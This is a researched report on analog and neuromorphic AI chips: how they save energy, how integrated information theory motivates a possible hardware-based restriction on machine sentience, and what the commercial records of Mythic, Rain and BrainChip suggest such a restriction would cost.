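# The commercial record of analog and neuromorphic AI chips, and what it says about the cost of a hardware-based sentience restriction

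## What are analog and neuromorphic chips, and why would a policy on machine sentience restrict them?

Analog and neuromorphic chips are two overlapping families of computer hardware, both designed differently from ordinary digital processors. An analog chip represents numbers as physical quantities such as voltages and currents, while a digital chip uses patterns of ones and zeros. A neuromorphic chip is organized like the brain in some ways, such as having neurons that signal only when something changes, and its circuits may be digital or analog. Companies including Mythic, Rain and BrainChip have spent years trying to sell these chips for AI, mainly by promising that they would use much less energy.

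Analog and neuromorphic chips also come up in discussions of whether machines could be conscious. On some theories, the answer depends on the physical structure of the hardware and not on the program it runs. A society that took those theories seriously might keep AI on ordinary digital chips to avoid creating conscious machines. How much it would lose by doing so depends on what the other chips can do better.

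### Why moving weights uses so much energy

A neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers it acquires during training. To produce an output, a computer multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, billions of times. Ordinary computers keep the weights in memory and do the arithmetic in a separate processor, an arrangement called the von Neumann architecture. The computer therefore has to move each weight to the processor before using it.

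Fetching a weight from memory takes far more energy than doing arithmetic with it. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model of the energy that large language models use, collects published measurements for Nvidia's A100, a widely used data-center processor. Reading one byte from the A100's main memory takes about 105 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and one arithmetic operation in its matrix unit takes 0.70. A weight typically occupies two bytes, and using it once takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Fetching the weight therefore takes about 210 picojoules, roughly 150 times the 1.4 picojoules needed to use it.

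The energy adds up over a whole model. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) considers a language model with 7 billion weights, which fill about 14 gigabytes. Reading them all from low-power memory, at 20 picojoules per bit, takes about 2.24 joules, and the computer must repeat this for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces. At the A100's rates, the reading would take about 1.5 joules and the useful arithmetic about a hundredth of a joule. Some surveys put the gap between the two higher. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of a hundredfold to a thousandfold, but its figures come from a much older generation of chip manufacturing, so the A100 numbers are probably a better guide.

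The 150 to 1 ratio is a worst case, because a data center can answer many users at once, reading each weight one time and using it for all of them. With 150 requests in a batch, the reading and the arithmetic would use about the same amount of energy. Processors also waste some arithmetic when batches are small, because their matrix units work on blocks of fixed size and fill the empty places with zeros. In tests with a model of 8 billion weights, Karfakis and colleagues found that this padding accounted for up to a fifth of the energy the chip used beyond its idle draw.

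Edge devices, such as cameras, drones and hearing aids that run AI locally, usually process a single stream of input, with no other users' requests to batch with it. They also tend to run on batteries. The time and energy needed to move weights are therefore hardest to avoid in small devices, at least for models too big to fit in the processor's on-chip memory.

### Multiplying with currents

Analog in-memory computing does the arithmetic inside the memory that stores the weights, so the weights don't have to move to a separate processor. The usual circuit is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a small adjustable component at each crossing. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) describes a version that uses memristors, components that hold whatever resistance an engineer sets.

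The multiplication relies on two laws of basic electricity. Each weight becomes a conductance, which measures how easily current passes through a component (the inverse of resistance), and each input becomes a voltage. When the circuit applies a voltage V to a component with conductance G, the current that flows is I = GV by Ohm's law. This current is the product of the weight and the input, and no processor has to calculate it. The components in one column all feed the same wire, where their currents add together by Kirchhoff's current law, so the total current on the wire is the sum of all the products.

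A column with weights of 3 and 5 and inputs of 2 and 4 should output 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26.

- The chip stores the weights as conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens and applies the inputs as 0.2 and 0.4 volts.
- The first component passes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 microamperes, and the second passes 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 microamperes.
- The shared wire carries 2.6 microamperes.
- A converter, a circuit that turns an analog signal into digital numbers or back, measures that current. On this scale each 0.1 microampere stands for one unit, so the converter puts out 26.

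Conductance cannot be negative, so a single conductance cannot represent a weight of −5. *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) describes the common solution, which is to put positive and negative weights in separate columns and subtract the negative column's current from the positive column's. In the example, 0.6 minus 2.0 is −1.4 microamperes, which represents −14, the result of 3 × 2 − 5 × 4.

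A real crossbar has many columns, which all work at once. A grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns does a million multiplications and additions in one step, without moving any weights. This is why companies claim large efficiency gains for the technique.

If the second component in the example drifts by 5 percent, from 5 to 5.25 microsiemens, the wire carries 2.7 microamperes and the converter outputs 27. An analog circuit passes this error on, whereas a disturbance of that size would not affect a digital circuit, which only has to distinguish ones from zeros. A memristor also has a limited number of settings that the circuit can reliably distinguish. *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* gives the example of six bits, or 64 levels. The rest of the system is normally digital, so the chip needs converters for both its inputs and its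 outputs, and these use energy and take up space. Every weight also needs at least one component, so a model with 7 billion weights needs at least 7 billion components.

### Signaling only when triggered

Spiking, or event-driven, processing saves energy differently, by skipping work. In a conventional network, every unit computes a value for every input, even if the value is zero or hasn't changed. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes a spiking network as one in which each artificial neuron sends nothing until it has received enough input from its neighbors, and then sends a brief pulse to the units downstream.

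Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 10, and signals worth 3 and 4 arrive. Its running total is 7, so it sends nothing, and the neurons after it have nothing to process. A third signal, worth 5, brings the total to 12, so the neuron fires and its total resets to zero.

The savings depend on how often the input changes. A security camera in an empty corridor produces nearly identical images all night. A conventional vision network would analyze each of them in full, while a spiking network fed by a sensor that reports only changes would sit almost idle until someone walked in. In a busy train station, much of the advantage would disappear. In *Digital neuromorphic technology* (2023), Furber, who works on the SpiNNaker neuromorphic computer at the University of Manchester, saw the most promise in this kind of sensing and in robot control. He also wrote that the hardware was ready but that knowledge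 of how to use it lagged behind, as did the software tools.

### Letting oscillators settle into an answer

Some designers want to go further and replace step-by-step calculation with a physical system that settles into a state representing the answer. The most common proposal uses coupled oscillators, which are circuits whose voltage rises and falls at a regular rate, wired together so that each affects the others. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) explains that the information is stored in each oscillator's phase, meaning how far along its cycle it is compared with a common reference.

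A positive connection between two oscillators pulls them into step, and a negative one pushes them half a cycle apart. In the standard mathematical description, the Kuramoto model, each phase φᵢ changes at a rate equal to the sum of Jᵢⱼ sin(φⱼ − φᵢ) over all the other oscillators, where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection. Each connected pair has an energy of −Jᵢⱼ cos(φⱼ − φᵢ), and the network moves toward phases that lower the total energy. To use the network as a computer, an engineer chooses the connections so that low energy corresponds to a good solution.

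For example, suppose three people have to split into two teams, and Bob does not get along with Ann or Carl. The engineer gives each person an oscillator and puts negative connections between Ann's and Bob's and between Bob's and Carl's. Ann's and Carl's oscillators end up in step, with Bob's half a cycle away, and the engineer can read the phases as two teams. If Ann and Carl dislike each other too, no split will please everyone. The three oscillators then settle a third of a cycle apart, and the engineer needs a rule for turning those phases into teams. Large versions of this puzzle turn up in scheduling and logistics. They are very hard for digital computers, and oscillators do not make them easy either, because a network can settle into a decent solution that is not the best one.

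Allibhoy and Pasqualetti show that the same mathematics can also store and recall patterns and carry out attention, the operation at the center of today's language models. Unconventional AI, a startup, has built an image generator that uses this approach. According to the company's *Un-0* page, the model starts with random phases, which evolve until they encode a picture. The oscillator hardware does not exist yet, The Next Web reported in June 2026, so the model currently runs as a simulation on ordinary computers.

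### Analog does not mean brain-like

People often use "analog" and "neuromorphic" as if they meant the same thing, because the first neuromorphic chips were analog. Neuromorphic engineering began in the 1980s with Carver Mead's group at Caltech, who noticed that the equations for ions flowing through a neuron resemble those for charge flowing through a transistor at low voltage. Mead's analog chips included an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea. The term now also covers digital and mixed designs, according to the review *Neuromorphic algorithms for brain implants*. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, define the field as a brain-inspired approach to designing hardware and algorithms.

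Many of the best-known neuromorphic chips are digital. Furber lists Intel's Loihi and Loihi 2, IBM's TrueNorth, Tsinghua University's Tianjic and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker. These systems compute their neurons' behavior with digital hardware or software. This lets them use the most advanced manufacturing processes and give the same result every time, but they give up some of the energy efficiency that analog circuits can offer in principle.

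Some analog computers are not modeled on the brain. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes machines that solve differential equations, which engineers use to model things that change over time. Suppose a quantity shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. A digital program starts at 1 and takes small steps, to 0.99, then 0.9801, and so on. An analog computer connects the output of a circuit called an integrator back to its own input, and the voltage falls along the right curve.

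The crossbar is harder to classify. It merges memory and processing, which Chandaria and colleagues treat as a neuromorphic feature, but it only multiplies and adds, and it need not contain anything that spikes.

### What integrated information theory claims about hardware

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives the clearest reason to care about chips. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, argue that consciousness is a property of physical systems whose parts affect one another so tightly that the whole has causal power beyond that of its parts. This is measured by Φ (phi), which is roughly how much of a system's influence over its own past and future states would be lost if it were cut where the cut does least damage. Every part has to affect the rest and be affected by it, so a system in which signals flow only one way has a Φ of zero. Φ depends on the physical hardware, not the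 software. In a computer that simulates a brain, each transistor connects to only a few others, and Tononi and Koch "suspect" that such a machine would divide into many tiny systems, each with a very low Φ. They conclude that digital computers "would experience next to nothing" even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain, just as simulating a star does not bend the space around the computer. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, later supported this conclusion with an analysis of a very simple computer, though critics dispute both the analysis and the theory.

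IIT does not limit consciousness to living tissue. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious in the same sense as a human if its causal structure were similar enough. Tononi and Koch imagine connecting a neuromorphic circuit to a person's brain so that it becomes part of what that person experiences. Chandaria and colleagues suggest that neuromorphic hardware is more likely than ordinary processors to have the physical integration that IIT requires. This is their own interpretation, based on the general architecture of such chips. No one can, in practice, calculate Φ exactly for any realistic system.

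### From the theory to a restriction

If IIT is right, the AI systems of 2026 are not conscious to any meaningful degree while they run on ordinary digital chips, however capable they become. The same network might be conscious on a chip whose physical parts act on one another in loops while computing. A society that wanted to avoid creating sentient machines could therefore limit the kinds of chip on which AI may run, which this report calls a hardware-based sentience restriction. The restriction could be narrow, covering only chips with such loops, or wide, covering every chip described as analog or neuromorphic. A wide restriction would be simpler to write, but it would also cover hardware that IIT gives no special reason to worry about.

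Lawmakers could consider such a restriction without being convinced of IIT. Chandaria and colleagues built a model that combines competing theories with evidence about current language models. Its estimates of the chance that these models have the capacity for consciousness ran from below 1 percent to about 80 percent, depending on the assumptions. They present this range as a sign of how much the assumptions matter, and it should not be read as a measurement. When experts disagree this much, a precaution might be worth taking if it cost little. But the restriction would help only if consciousness depends on hardware. If the right computation is enough, as the rival view holds, moving AI to a different chip would not affect whether it is conscious, and a restriction could give false comfort.

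No law yet appears to restrict AI chips on grounds of sentience. Legislators have instead focused on AI's legal status. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 US states where lawmakers have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal status or declare it not conscious. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would have state law treat all AI systems as non-sentient. Such a declaration would govern how courts treat AI systems without affecting whether those systems are sentient.

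The closest proposal to a hardware restriction in the research literature concerns software design. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, calls for network architectures designed so that as few theories of consciousness as possible could apply to them. One of Hoel's reference points is a lookup table, which only matches an input to a stored output. Hoel argues that machines that feel nothing cannot suffer, and that people could switch them off or change them without wronging anyone. The same reasons would support a rule on chips. Hoel expects many developers to accept these architectures "just in case" once they are available, which again assumes that the precaution costs little.

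### What a restriction would cost

The cost of a restriction is its forgone value, the benefit that restricted chips would have brought beyond the best permitted digital alternative. If an analog chip would have cut a hearing aid's battery use by 50 percent, and the best permitted digital chip would have cut it by 40 percent, the forgone value is a saving of 10 percent of the original battery use.

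A restriction is unlikely to put any task out of reach. Ulmann and colleagues review mathematical results showing that analog and digital machines can compute the same things, once one allows for the noise in every physical device. A restriction could still make some tasks slower, more expensive or more energy-intensive. Researchers disagree about how much speed could be lost. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti write that oscillator computers escape the theoretical limits that make certain problems so slow on digital machines. Ulmann and colleagues are more cautious. They note that one can always make an analog machine look faster by rescaling time, and that under a fairer measure of effort the two kinds of machine can solve the same problems efficiently. On that account, it would be a mistake to count on an analog speedup that no digital chip could match.

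The commercial record is one source of evidence about the size of the practical advantage. Customers who buy an analog or neuromorphic chip have usually compared it with a digital one, because the choice affects their battery life, heat or price. But the record is an imperfect guide to the value that a restriction would forgo. Sales to date are weak evidence about chips that nobody has built yet, and a lack of sales is hard to interpret because a startup can run out of money before anyone finds out whether its chip worked well.

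## What happened to Mythic and Rain?

Mythic and Rain both set out to sell AI chips that do arithmetic inside memory, and both ran short of money before they had significant sales. Mythic ran out in November 2022, recovered, and raised $125 million three years later. Rain, whose investors included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, laid off nearly all its staff in June 2025 and later sold some of its patents to OpenAI.

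### Mythic's first chip

Mythic stores a network's weights in flash memory, the kind used in phones and USB sticks. A flash cell is a transistor that traps electric charge, and the amount trapped determines how easily current flows through it. Each cell can therefore hold a weight and multiply by it, as the components of a crossbar do. Flash also keeps its charge when the power is off, so the chip doesn't have to load its weights from another memory every time it starts.

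The first-generation chip, the M1076, became available for evaluation in July 2021, according to Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Expands Product Lineup with New Scalable, Power-Efficient Analog Matrix Processor*. It can store 79.69 million 8-bit weights, so each cell must hold one of 256 distinguishable levels of charge. IEEE's *Feed Your Mind*, the notice for a talk about the chip, also lists 19,456 converters, or one for about every 4,100 weights. The chip combines analog and digital parts. Mythic's *Breakthrough AI Inference at the edge* describes a grid of tiles, each with a flash array and its converters, a small digital processor, some ordinary memory and a router that passes data to other tiles. The whole chip can do up to 25 trillion operations a second.

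Eighty million weights are enough for many networks that recognize objects in images, but a language model with 7 billion weights would need 88 M1076 chips. Mythic therefore aimed the M1076 at cameras, drones and robots. Mythic (2023) reported that the chip could find objects in full high-definition video with a delay of 33 milliseconds, about the time between two frames of ordinary video.

Investors had put $165.2 million into Mythic's plan by May 2021. The venture capital firm DCVC first invested in 2016, and the defense company Lockheed Martin followed in March 2018. Washington Technology's *Lockheed makes second investment in AI chip maker* (2019) reported that Lockheed Martin invested again the next year, in a $30 million round. In May 2021 the asset manager BlackRock and Hewlett Packard Enterprise led a $70 million round. Mythic planned to spend the new money on mass production and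 on designing its next chip, according to Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Raises $70 Million in Series C Funding* (2021).

### Out of cash, and a small rescue

Eighteen months after that round, Mythic had spent the money. *Mythic strapped for cash* (Manners, 2022) quoted a LinkedIn post by Ty Garibay, Mythic's vice president of engineering, who was looking for a new job. He wrote that the company had run out of runway with its investors "before we could get to revenue."

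In March 2023 Mythic announced $13 million in rescue funding. The money came from three existing investors, DCVC, Atreides Management and Lux Capital, and two new ones, Catapult Ventures and the investment firm of Hermann Hauser, a founder of Acorn Computers. Dave Fick, a co-founder and previously chief technology officer, became chief executive. The company had restructured around a small team and kept only its most distinctive technology in-house.

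In the same announcement, Mythic said that the M1076 was "already shipping to high-profile customers like Lockheed Martin." This seems to conflict with Garibay's remark four months earlier that the company had not reached revenue, but both could be true if the shipments were free samples, or orders too small for an engineering chief to count as revenue. Lockheed Martin had also owned part of Mythic for five years, so it had reasons to try the chip that an ordinary customer would not have. The shipments are better evidence that the chip worked well enough to test than that there was a market for it.

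Mythic also said that a successor, the M2000 series, would be nearing production in 2024. The company no longer lists the M2000 among its products, and its next chip is now due in 2027.

### Refinancing in 2025

Taner Ozcelik became Mythic's chief executive in June 2024. He had spent ten years at Nvidia, where he founded the automotive chip business, which grew to several hundred million dollars in revenue, according to Business Wire. Under him, Mythic redesigned its chips and put more work into software so that customers could run networks they had written for other processors.

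In December 2025 Mythic (2025) announced that it had raised $125 million. DCVC led the round, and the other investors included the venture firm NEA, SoftBank's Korean venture arm, Honda and Lockheed Martin.

Mythic appears to have raised about $303 million in total, though sources disagree. The company reported a total of $178 million in March 2023, which fits the $165.2 million it had raised by 2021 plus the $13 million rescue, and it has since raised another $125 million. SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025) put the total after that round at "more than $175 million," probably because it used the old total without adding the new money.

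In February 2026, Mythic and Honda announced that Honda's research subsidiary would license Mythic's technology and that the two companies would develop a chip for cars together (Mythic, 2026). In March, Mythic licensed flash cells for its next generation of chips from a subsidiary of Microchip Technology, a large American chipmaker. According to Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026), the cells store up to 8 bits, keep their data for ten years and survive 100,000 rewrites. The underlying type of flash has shipped in 150 billion units, so Mythic does not depend on an exotic material that factories would have to learn to make.

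### Why an analog company bought a digital one

On 19 May 2026, Mythic announced that it had bought Videantis, a German company that designs digital processors (Edge AI and Vision Alliance, *Mythic Acquires Videantis to Build the World's Most Energy-Efficient AI Compute Platform*, 2026). Mythic dates the deal to January 2026 on its homepage, *Changing the world, not the planet*. Mythic's lawyers at Taylor Wessing (2026) wrote that it closed "earlier this year," once the German authorities had approved the foreign investment. Mythic paid in cash and shares.

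In *Mythic and Videantis*, Harold (2026) interviewed the heads of both companies about their reasons. Ozcelik explained that the analog part of Mythic's technology can only multiply matrices. He estimated that this is 95 percent of the work in running a neural network, but digital hardware has to do the other 5 percent efficiently or the savings disappear. The M1076 already had small digital processors in its tiles. Videantis brought a more capable design and software that had been in commercial use for years.

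It also brought Mythic a history of sales. Carsten Reuter, the managing director of Videantis, told Harold that its most successful product, a chip design for rearview cameras, was running in more than 30 million cars. Videantis had about 20 employees. It licensed the design to a large semiconductor company instead of making the chips itself, and sold the accompanying software. The car-parts supplier Continental assembled the camera, which could trigger emergency braking and used less than a watt.

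Mythic now advertises these cars on its homepage, under a heading about being ready for the automotive market "from day one." But the chips in them are digital, and carmakers adopted them before Mythic owned the company, so they are not evidence of demand for analog computing. If anything, they are an example of a digital edge device working on a very small power budget.

### What Mythic has shipped

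Mythic's first analog chip is still the only one customers can get, and its other products are not yet available. The company now sells the chip as the M1, with the same speed and almost exactly the same number of weights as the M1076 of 2021. Mythic describes the M1 as the leading analog computing chip "in customers' hands today," with uses in cars, robots and defense, and invites companies to evaluate it. It does not give unit sales or revenue in that description or in its funding announcements.

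| Product | What it is | Status in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Chip for cameras, drones and robots | Available for evaluation |
| Vanguard | Analog die and digital die in one package | Due in 2027 |
| Starlight | Camera sensor with an analog chip underneath | In development |
| Mead | Language-model chip for consumer devices | In development |
| Honda chip | Processor for driver assistance and self-driving | Tests in cars planned for the late 2020s or early 2030s |

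Lockheed Martin remains the only named customer for shipped chips. In *Defense & Sensing*, Mythic writes that its partnership with Lockheed moves its technology "from prototype to fielded capability," but names no weapon, vehicle or program that contains the chip. On the same page, Mythic introduces an advisory board of former officials and officers to help get the technology into military programs, so much of that work evidently remains to be done.

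Starlight is meant to help small cameras take clear pictures in the dark. A layer of light sensors sits directly on top of a Mythic chip, which runs a neural network that brightens and cleans up the picture before it leaves the sensor. The chip has to use very little power because heat spoils the readings of the sensors above it. Ozcelik said that even a small digital signal processor would be too hot to put there. If he is right, analog can do something here that digital cannot. In January 2026 he expected the designs for both the sensor and its chip to be finished and sent to a factory within the year, according to an EE Times article excerpted in Image Sensors World's *Mythic image sensor* (2026). Mythic still lists Starlight as in development on its *Project Starlight* page. The video on that page shows a dark street scene becoming clear enough to make out pedestrians, but Mythic produced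 it with the M1, not with a Starlight sensor.

Vanguard is the real successor to the M1. According to *Analog Era, Scaled Up*, each analog die will have 30 million computing cells and 4,096 converters. That is fewer cells than the M1 has, because Mythic plans to combine many dies into large systems, with configurations of more than 1,024. The company hopes to run language models on these systems, including ones with a trillion weights. If each cell holds one weight, a model with 7 billion weights would need about 230 analog dies, and a model with a trillion would need more than 33,000.

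Mead, named after the neuromorphic pioneer Carver Mead, is the most ambitious product on the list. It would use a denser type of flash that stacks 300 or more layers of cells. In *Meet Mead*, Mythic promises a fingernail-sized chip that holds 175 billion weights and uses less than a watt. That would be about 2,200 times as many weights as the M1.

### What "100 times more efficient" refers to

Mythic's main selling point is its claim that its technology is 100 times more energy-efficient than the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most AI. In the December 2025 announcement, Mythic claims 120 trillion operations per second per watt and compares this with "today's top-of-the-line GPUs (including memory transfers)," but it does not name the GPU or the task.

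The M1, the chip Mythic has on sale, does 25 trillion operations a second at about 3 watts, or roughly 8 trillion per watt, a fifteenth of the 120 trillion Mythic advertises. DCVC, in *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI's power wall*, calls the numbers "measured performance metrics, validated in production silicon," but other descriptions tie them to chips that are not out yet. Microchip wrote in March 2026 that Mythic's chips "are targeted to be" up to 100 times more efficient than GPUs, and in *Manufacturing & Supply Chain* Mythic itself assigns the 120 trillion to the Vanguard platform, due in 2027. The figure is best read as a design target, though Mythic may have measured something like it on test circuits.

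The advertised 120 trillion operations per joule also seems to leave out some of the system's energy use. Mythic says one multiplication and addition takes 17 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). Counting that as two operations gives about 118 trillion operations per joule, which is almost exactly the advertised figure. So that figure appears to cover the analog multiplication and very little else. A working system also uses energy to run its digital processors and to send data between chips.

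The result of the comparison also depends heavily on how the GPU is used. In measurements that Karfakis and colleagues collected, Nvidia's A100 uses 1.4 picojoules for one multiplication and addition, and another 210 to fetch the weight.

- If the A100 serves one user at a time, each multiplication and addition costs about 211 picojoules, or 12,000 times Mythic's 17 femtojoules.
- If it reads each weight once for 150 users, the cost falls to 2.8 picojoules, or 165 times Mythic's figure.
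- If it serves so many users that fetching costs almost nothing, the ratio is about 80.

A hundredfold advantage is therefore plausible for the multiplication alone, even against a busy GPU, though the A100 dates from 2020 and newer processors do better. The calculation is much less informative about a complete system.

Mythic claims a smaller advantage when it compares its existing chips with the digital alternatives that a camera or drone maker would consider. In 2023 it described the M1076 as ten times more power-efficient than digital solutions. It also claims a tenfold advantage in a video on its defense page, which compares its object detection with that of Jetson, Nvidia's line of small computers for robots and other edge devices. These are also the company's own numbers, but a maker of edge devices would learn more from them than from a comparison with a data-center GPU.

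Mythic says that in internal benchmarks on language models with a trillion weights, its chips produced up to 750 times as many tokens per second per watt as Nvidia's best GPUs. Holding such a model would take about 12,500 M1 chips, so the figure is almost certainly a projection. SiliconANGLE reported it as a test result and left out "per watt."

The Honda project depends heavily on reaching the target of 120 trillion operations per second per watt. Honda and Mythic want more than 100,000 trillion operations per second in a car. At the target efficiency, that would take about 830 watts, which a car could supply. At the M1's efficiency, it would take 4,000 chips and 12,000 watts.

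Ozcelik told EE Times that a newcomer's advantage "has to be at least one hundred times, hopefully more," because Nvidia is so well established in data centers.

### Rain's brain-inspired designs

Rain started in 2017 with a more radical idea than Mythic's. Its early designs were analog and linked memristors through a random tangle of tiny wires, loosely like the connections in a brain. Rain also wanted its chips to learn, whereas Mythic's M1 runs networks already trained on other computers.

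The learning method, equilibrium propagation, compares two settled states of a circuit. Engineers apply an input as a set of voltages and wait for the circuit to settle. They then push the output voltages slightly toward the correct answer and let the circuit settle again. Each memristor's conductance changes according to how the voltage across it differs between the two states. If the push lowered that voltage, the conductance goes up a little, so that next time the circuit settles closer to the correct answer without the push. Each memristor can adjust using only the voltages at its own two ends, whereas ordinary training has to calculate corrections and send them back through the whole network.

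Rain claimed on this basis that its chips could provide 100 times the computing power of GPUs and, for training, 10,000 times the energy efficiency, according to a Wired article that IT-Branschen reposted. It taped out a demonstration chip in 2021 but never brought the design to market. Rain had largely stopped being an analog company by the time it ran out of money, because it had since switched to digital in-memory computing, which puts ordinary digital arithmetic circuits next to the memory cells. This approach still saves energy on moving weights and avoids the errors of analog signals, but it no longer uses currents to multiply.

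### The letter from OpenAI

Altman invested more than $1 million in Rain in 2018, according to Data Center Dynamics. In 2019 OpenAI, with Altman as chief executive, signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they were available.

The letter was nonbinding, though news reports in late 2023 made it sound like a firm order. Wired's headline, as reposted by AIPressRoom, was *OpenAI Committed to Buying $51 Million of AI Chips From a Startup*. The letter also depended on a successful pilot of the chips, a person with knowledge of the agreement told The Information, and OpenAI never bought any. Rain had told investors that its first chips could ship as early as October 2024.

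Rain still cited the letter to investors, alongside Altman's personal stake. It also claimed to have held advanced talks with Google, Oracle, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft declined to comment to Wired, and the others did not respond.

By April 2022 Rain had raised $33 million in total. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company, Aramco, led the latest round, which valued Rain at $90 million before the new money. In 2023 the US government forced Prosperity7 to sell its stake after a national security review. Rain kept the money but lost the investor it would normally have asked first for more.

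### The end of Rain

Rain had told investors, correctly, that its cash would last until early 2025. In February 2025 it had trouble raising money and began looking for a buyer. AIM Research's *Rain AI's Neuromorphic Vision Hits Financial Hurdles* reported that a planned $150 million funding round had collapsed and that the company sought a $3 million bridge loan to keep going. It also reported that Rain had struggled to get contracts or letters of intent. Jack Kendall, a co-founder, had recently become its third chief executive in about two years.

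OpenAI considered acquiring Rain but decided against it. The Information's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* gives the fullest account of the talks, citing people with knowledge of them. Richard Ho, then OpenAI's head of hardware, told Rain that OpenAI did not want its intellectual property but might want its people. Rain's executives were then told to rank every employee in a spreadsheet and describe their strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI did not go ahead with the hires, and Rain laid off nearly everyone in June 2025.

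OpenAI did buy a number of Rain's patents "a few months later," which puts the sale in the second half of 2025, most likely in the autumn. The Information could not find out the price.

*OpenAI Acquires Rain AI in Undisclosed Deal* (2026), from the deal-tracking site Signalbase, however, lists a purchase of the entire company on 6 August 2026. The Information's account is more credible, because it draws on several people who knew about the talks and explains why OpenAI turned the company down. It also came out at about the same time, so Signalbase probably picked up the news about the patents and recorded it as an acquisition.

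### Why one company found new money

When Mythic ran out of cash, it had a working chip that could run standard vision networks on a few watts. Customers had been able to try it for more than a year, but Mythic had not shown that enough of them would pay for it, so the main risk for a new investor was weak sales. Rain had a demonstration chip from a design it had abandoned and a newer design that had not passed the pilot on which its most important order depended. A new investor in Rain therefore faced the added risk that the product would not work.

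Mythic needed less money to survive, too. It shrank to a small team and went 33 months after the $13 million rescue before announcing another round. If it had no other money, the $13 million came to about $400,000 a month. Rain had about 40 employees in 2023 and tried to raise $150 million, more than four times everything it had raised by April 2022. By the time it sought only $3 million, it was already looking for a buyer.

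Investors also mattered. DCVC had backed Mythic since 2016 and invested in both the rescue and the large 2025 round. Lockheed Martin and Honda, which joined in 2025, had possible uses for the chips in their own products. Rain had lost its lead investor because of the security review. Altman's involvement had brought it attention and the letter but no order, and OpenAI's decision not to buy Rain probably made the company harder to sell to anyone else.

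DCVC says it led the new round because electricity is becoming the main limit on AI, Mythic's chips now work with existing software, and Ozcelik brought commercial discipline. DCVC already owned part of Mythic and would profit if others agreed, so this is partly a sales pitch. But it and the other investors put in $125 million after the first chip had failed to sell well enough to keep the company going. They are betting on Vanguard and the chips after it, which customers won't be able to judge until 2027 at the earliest.

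Rain's failure is weak evidence for or against analog computing. Rain never turned its analog design into a product that customers could compare with a digital chip, and the design it was working on at the end was digital.

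## What has BrainChip sold?

BrainChip has earned about $10 million since the start of 2021, from licenses, engineering work and a small number of chips. It lost about $129 million over the same period. The company designs Akida, a digital neuromorphic processor for edge devices. Peter van der Made founded it in 2004. Its shares have traded on the Australian Securities Exchange since 2015, so it has to publish its accounts, which makes its sales much easier to follow than those of Mythic or Rain. BrainChip reports in US dollars, and A$ marks Australian dollars here.

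### How Akida works

Akida saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. In a typical vision network, a unit outputs zero when its total is negative, so many of the values passed between layers are zeros. Multiplying a weight by zero adds nothing to the answer, but a simple processor does it anyway. Akida treats each nonzero value as an event and does arithmetic only when an event arrives.

Suppose one layer passes 1,000 values to a layer of 200 units, and every unit uses every value. That takes 200,000 multiplications. If 700 of the values are zero, Akida can skip 140,000 multiplications and do the other 60,000. The answer is the same because the skipped products would all have been zero.

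Akida's design is a compromise between a spiking network and a conventional one. In BrainChip's *Annual General Meeting CEO and Chairman's Address* (2026), van der Made explained that deep learning had taken over the field by the time the company set out to build a chip. BrainChip therefore designed Akida to run networks trained with deep learning and to keep learning on the chip afterwards. The first chips store values in 1, 2 or 4 bits, so each value has at most 16 levels.

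Akida does all of this in digital circuits, so it avoids the current drift that affects analog crossbars. Whether a restriction would cover it depends on how lawmakers define the restricted chips. Like analog crossbars, Akida is designed to move weights as little as possible. *BrainChip puts Akida in every slot* (Peddie, 2026) describes the design as a bet on "memory-near-compute," or placing memory close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Some conventional AI processors also place memory this way and skip zeros, so neither technique is unique to neuromorphic chips.

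BrainChip aims Akida at devices that must interpret sensor readings on very little power, such as drones, radar sets and wearables. Van der Made described to shareholders a system designed by Kevin D. Johnson of IBM, in which Akida chips sit next to cameras, radios and microphones in the field. Each chip identifies what its sensor has picked up and sends on a 128-byte record. An uncompressed high-definition image takes about 6 million bytes, so sending the record instead greatly reduces radio traffic. But a conventional low-power chip beside the camera could send the same record, so Akida's value depends on how much less energy it would use.

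BrainChip's Van der Made also passed on a claim that an Akida chip had recognized a change in a speaker's voice in 71 microseconds, 300 times faster than the 20 to 50 milliseconds that a retail trader's order takes to go through. The ratio is no evidence that Akida is faster than other chips, because classifying a sound and executing a trade are different tasks.

### Five and a half years of accounts

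| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.6 million | $21.0 million |
| 2022 | $5.1 million | $22.1 million |
| 2023 | $0.2 million | $28.9 million |
| 2024 | $0.4 million | $24.4 million |
| 2025 | $1.9 million | $20.5 million |
| First half of 2026 | $1.2 million | $12.0 million |

By June 30, 2026, BrainChip had accumulated losses of $230.6 million, according to its *Half-year Report 2026* (2026). Not all of that was cash, because the company pays its staff partly in shares and options. Its reserve for such payments stood at about $54 million.

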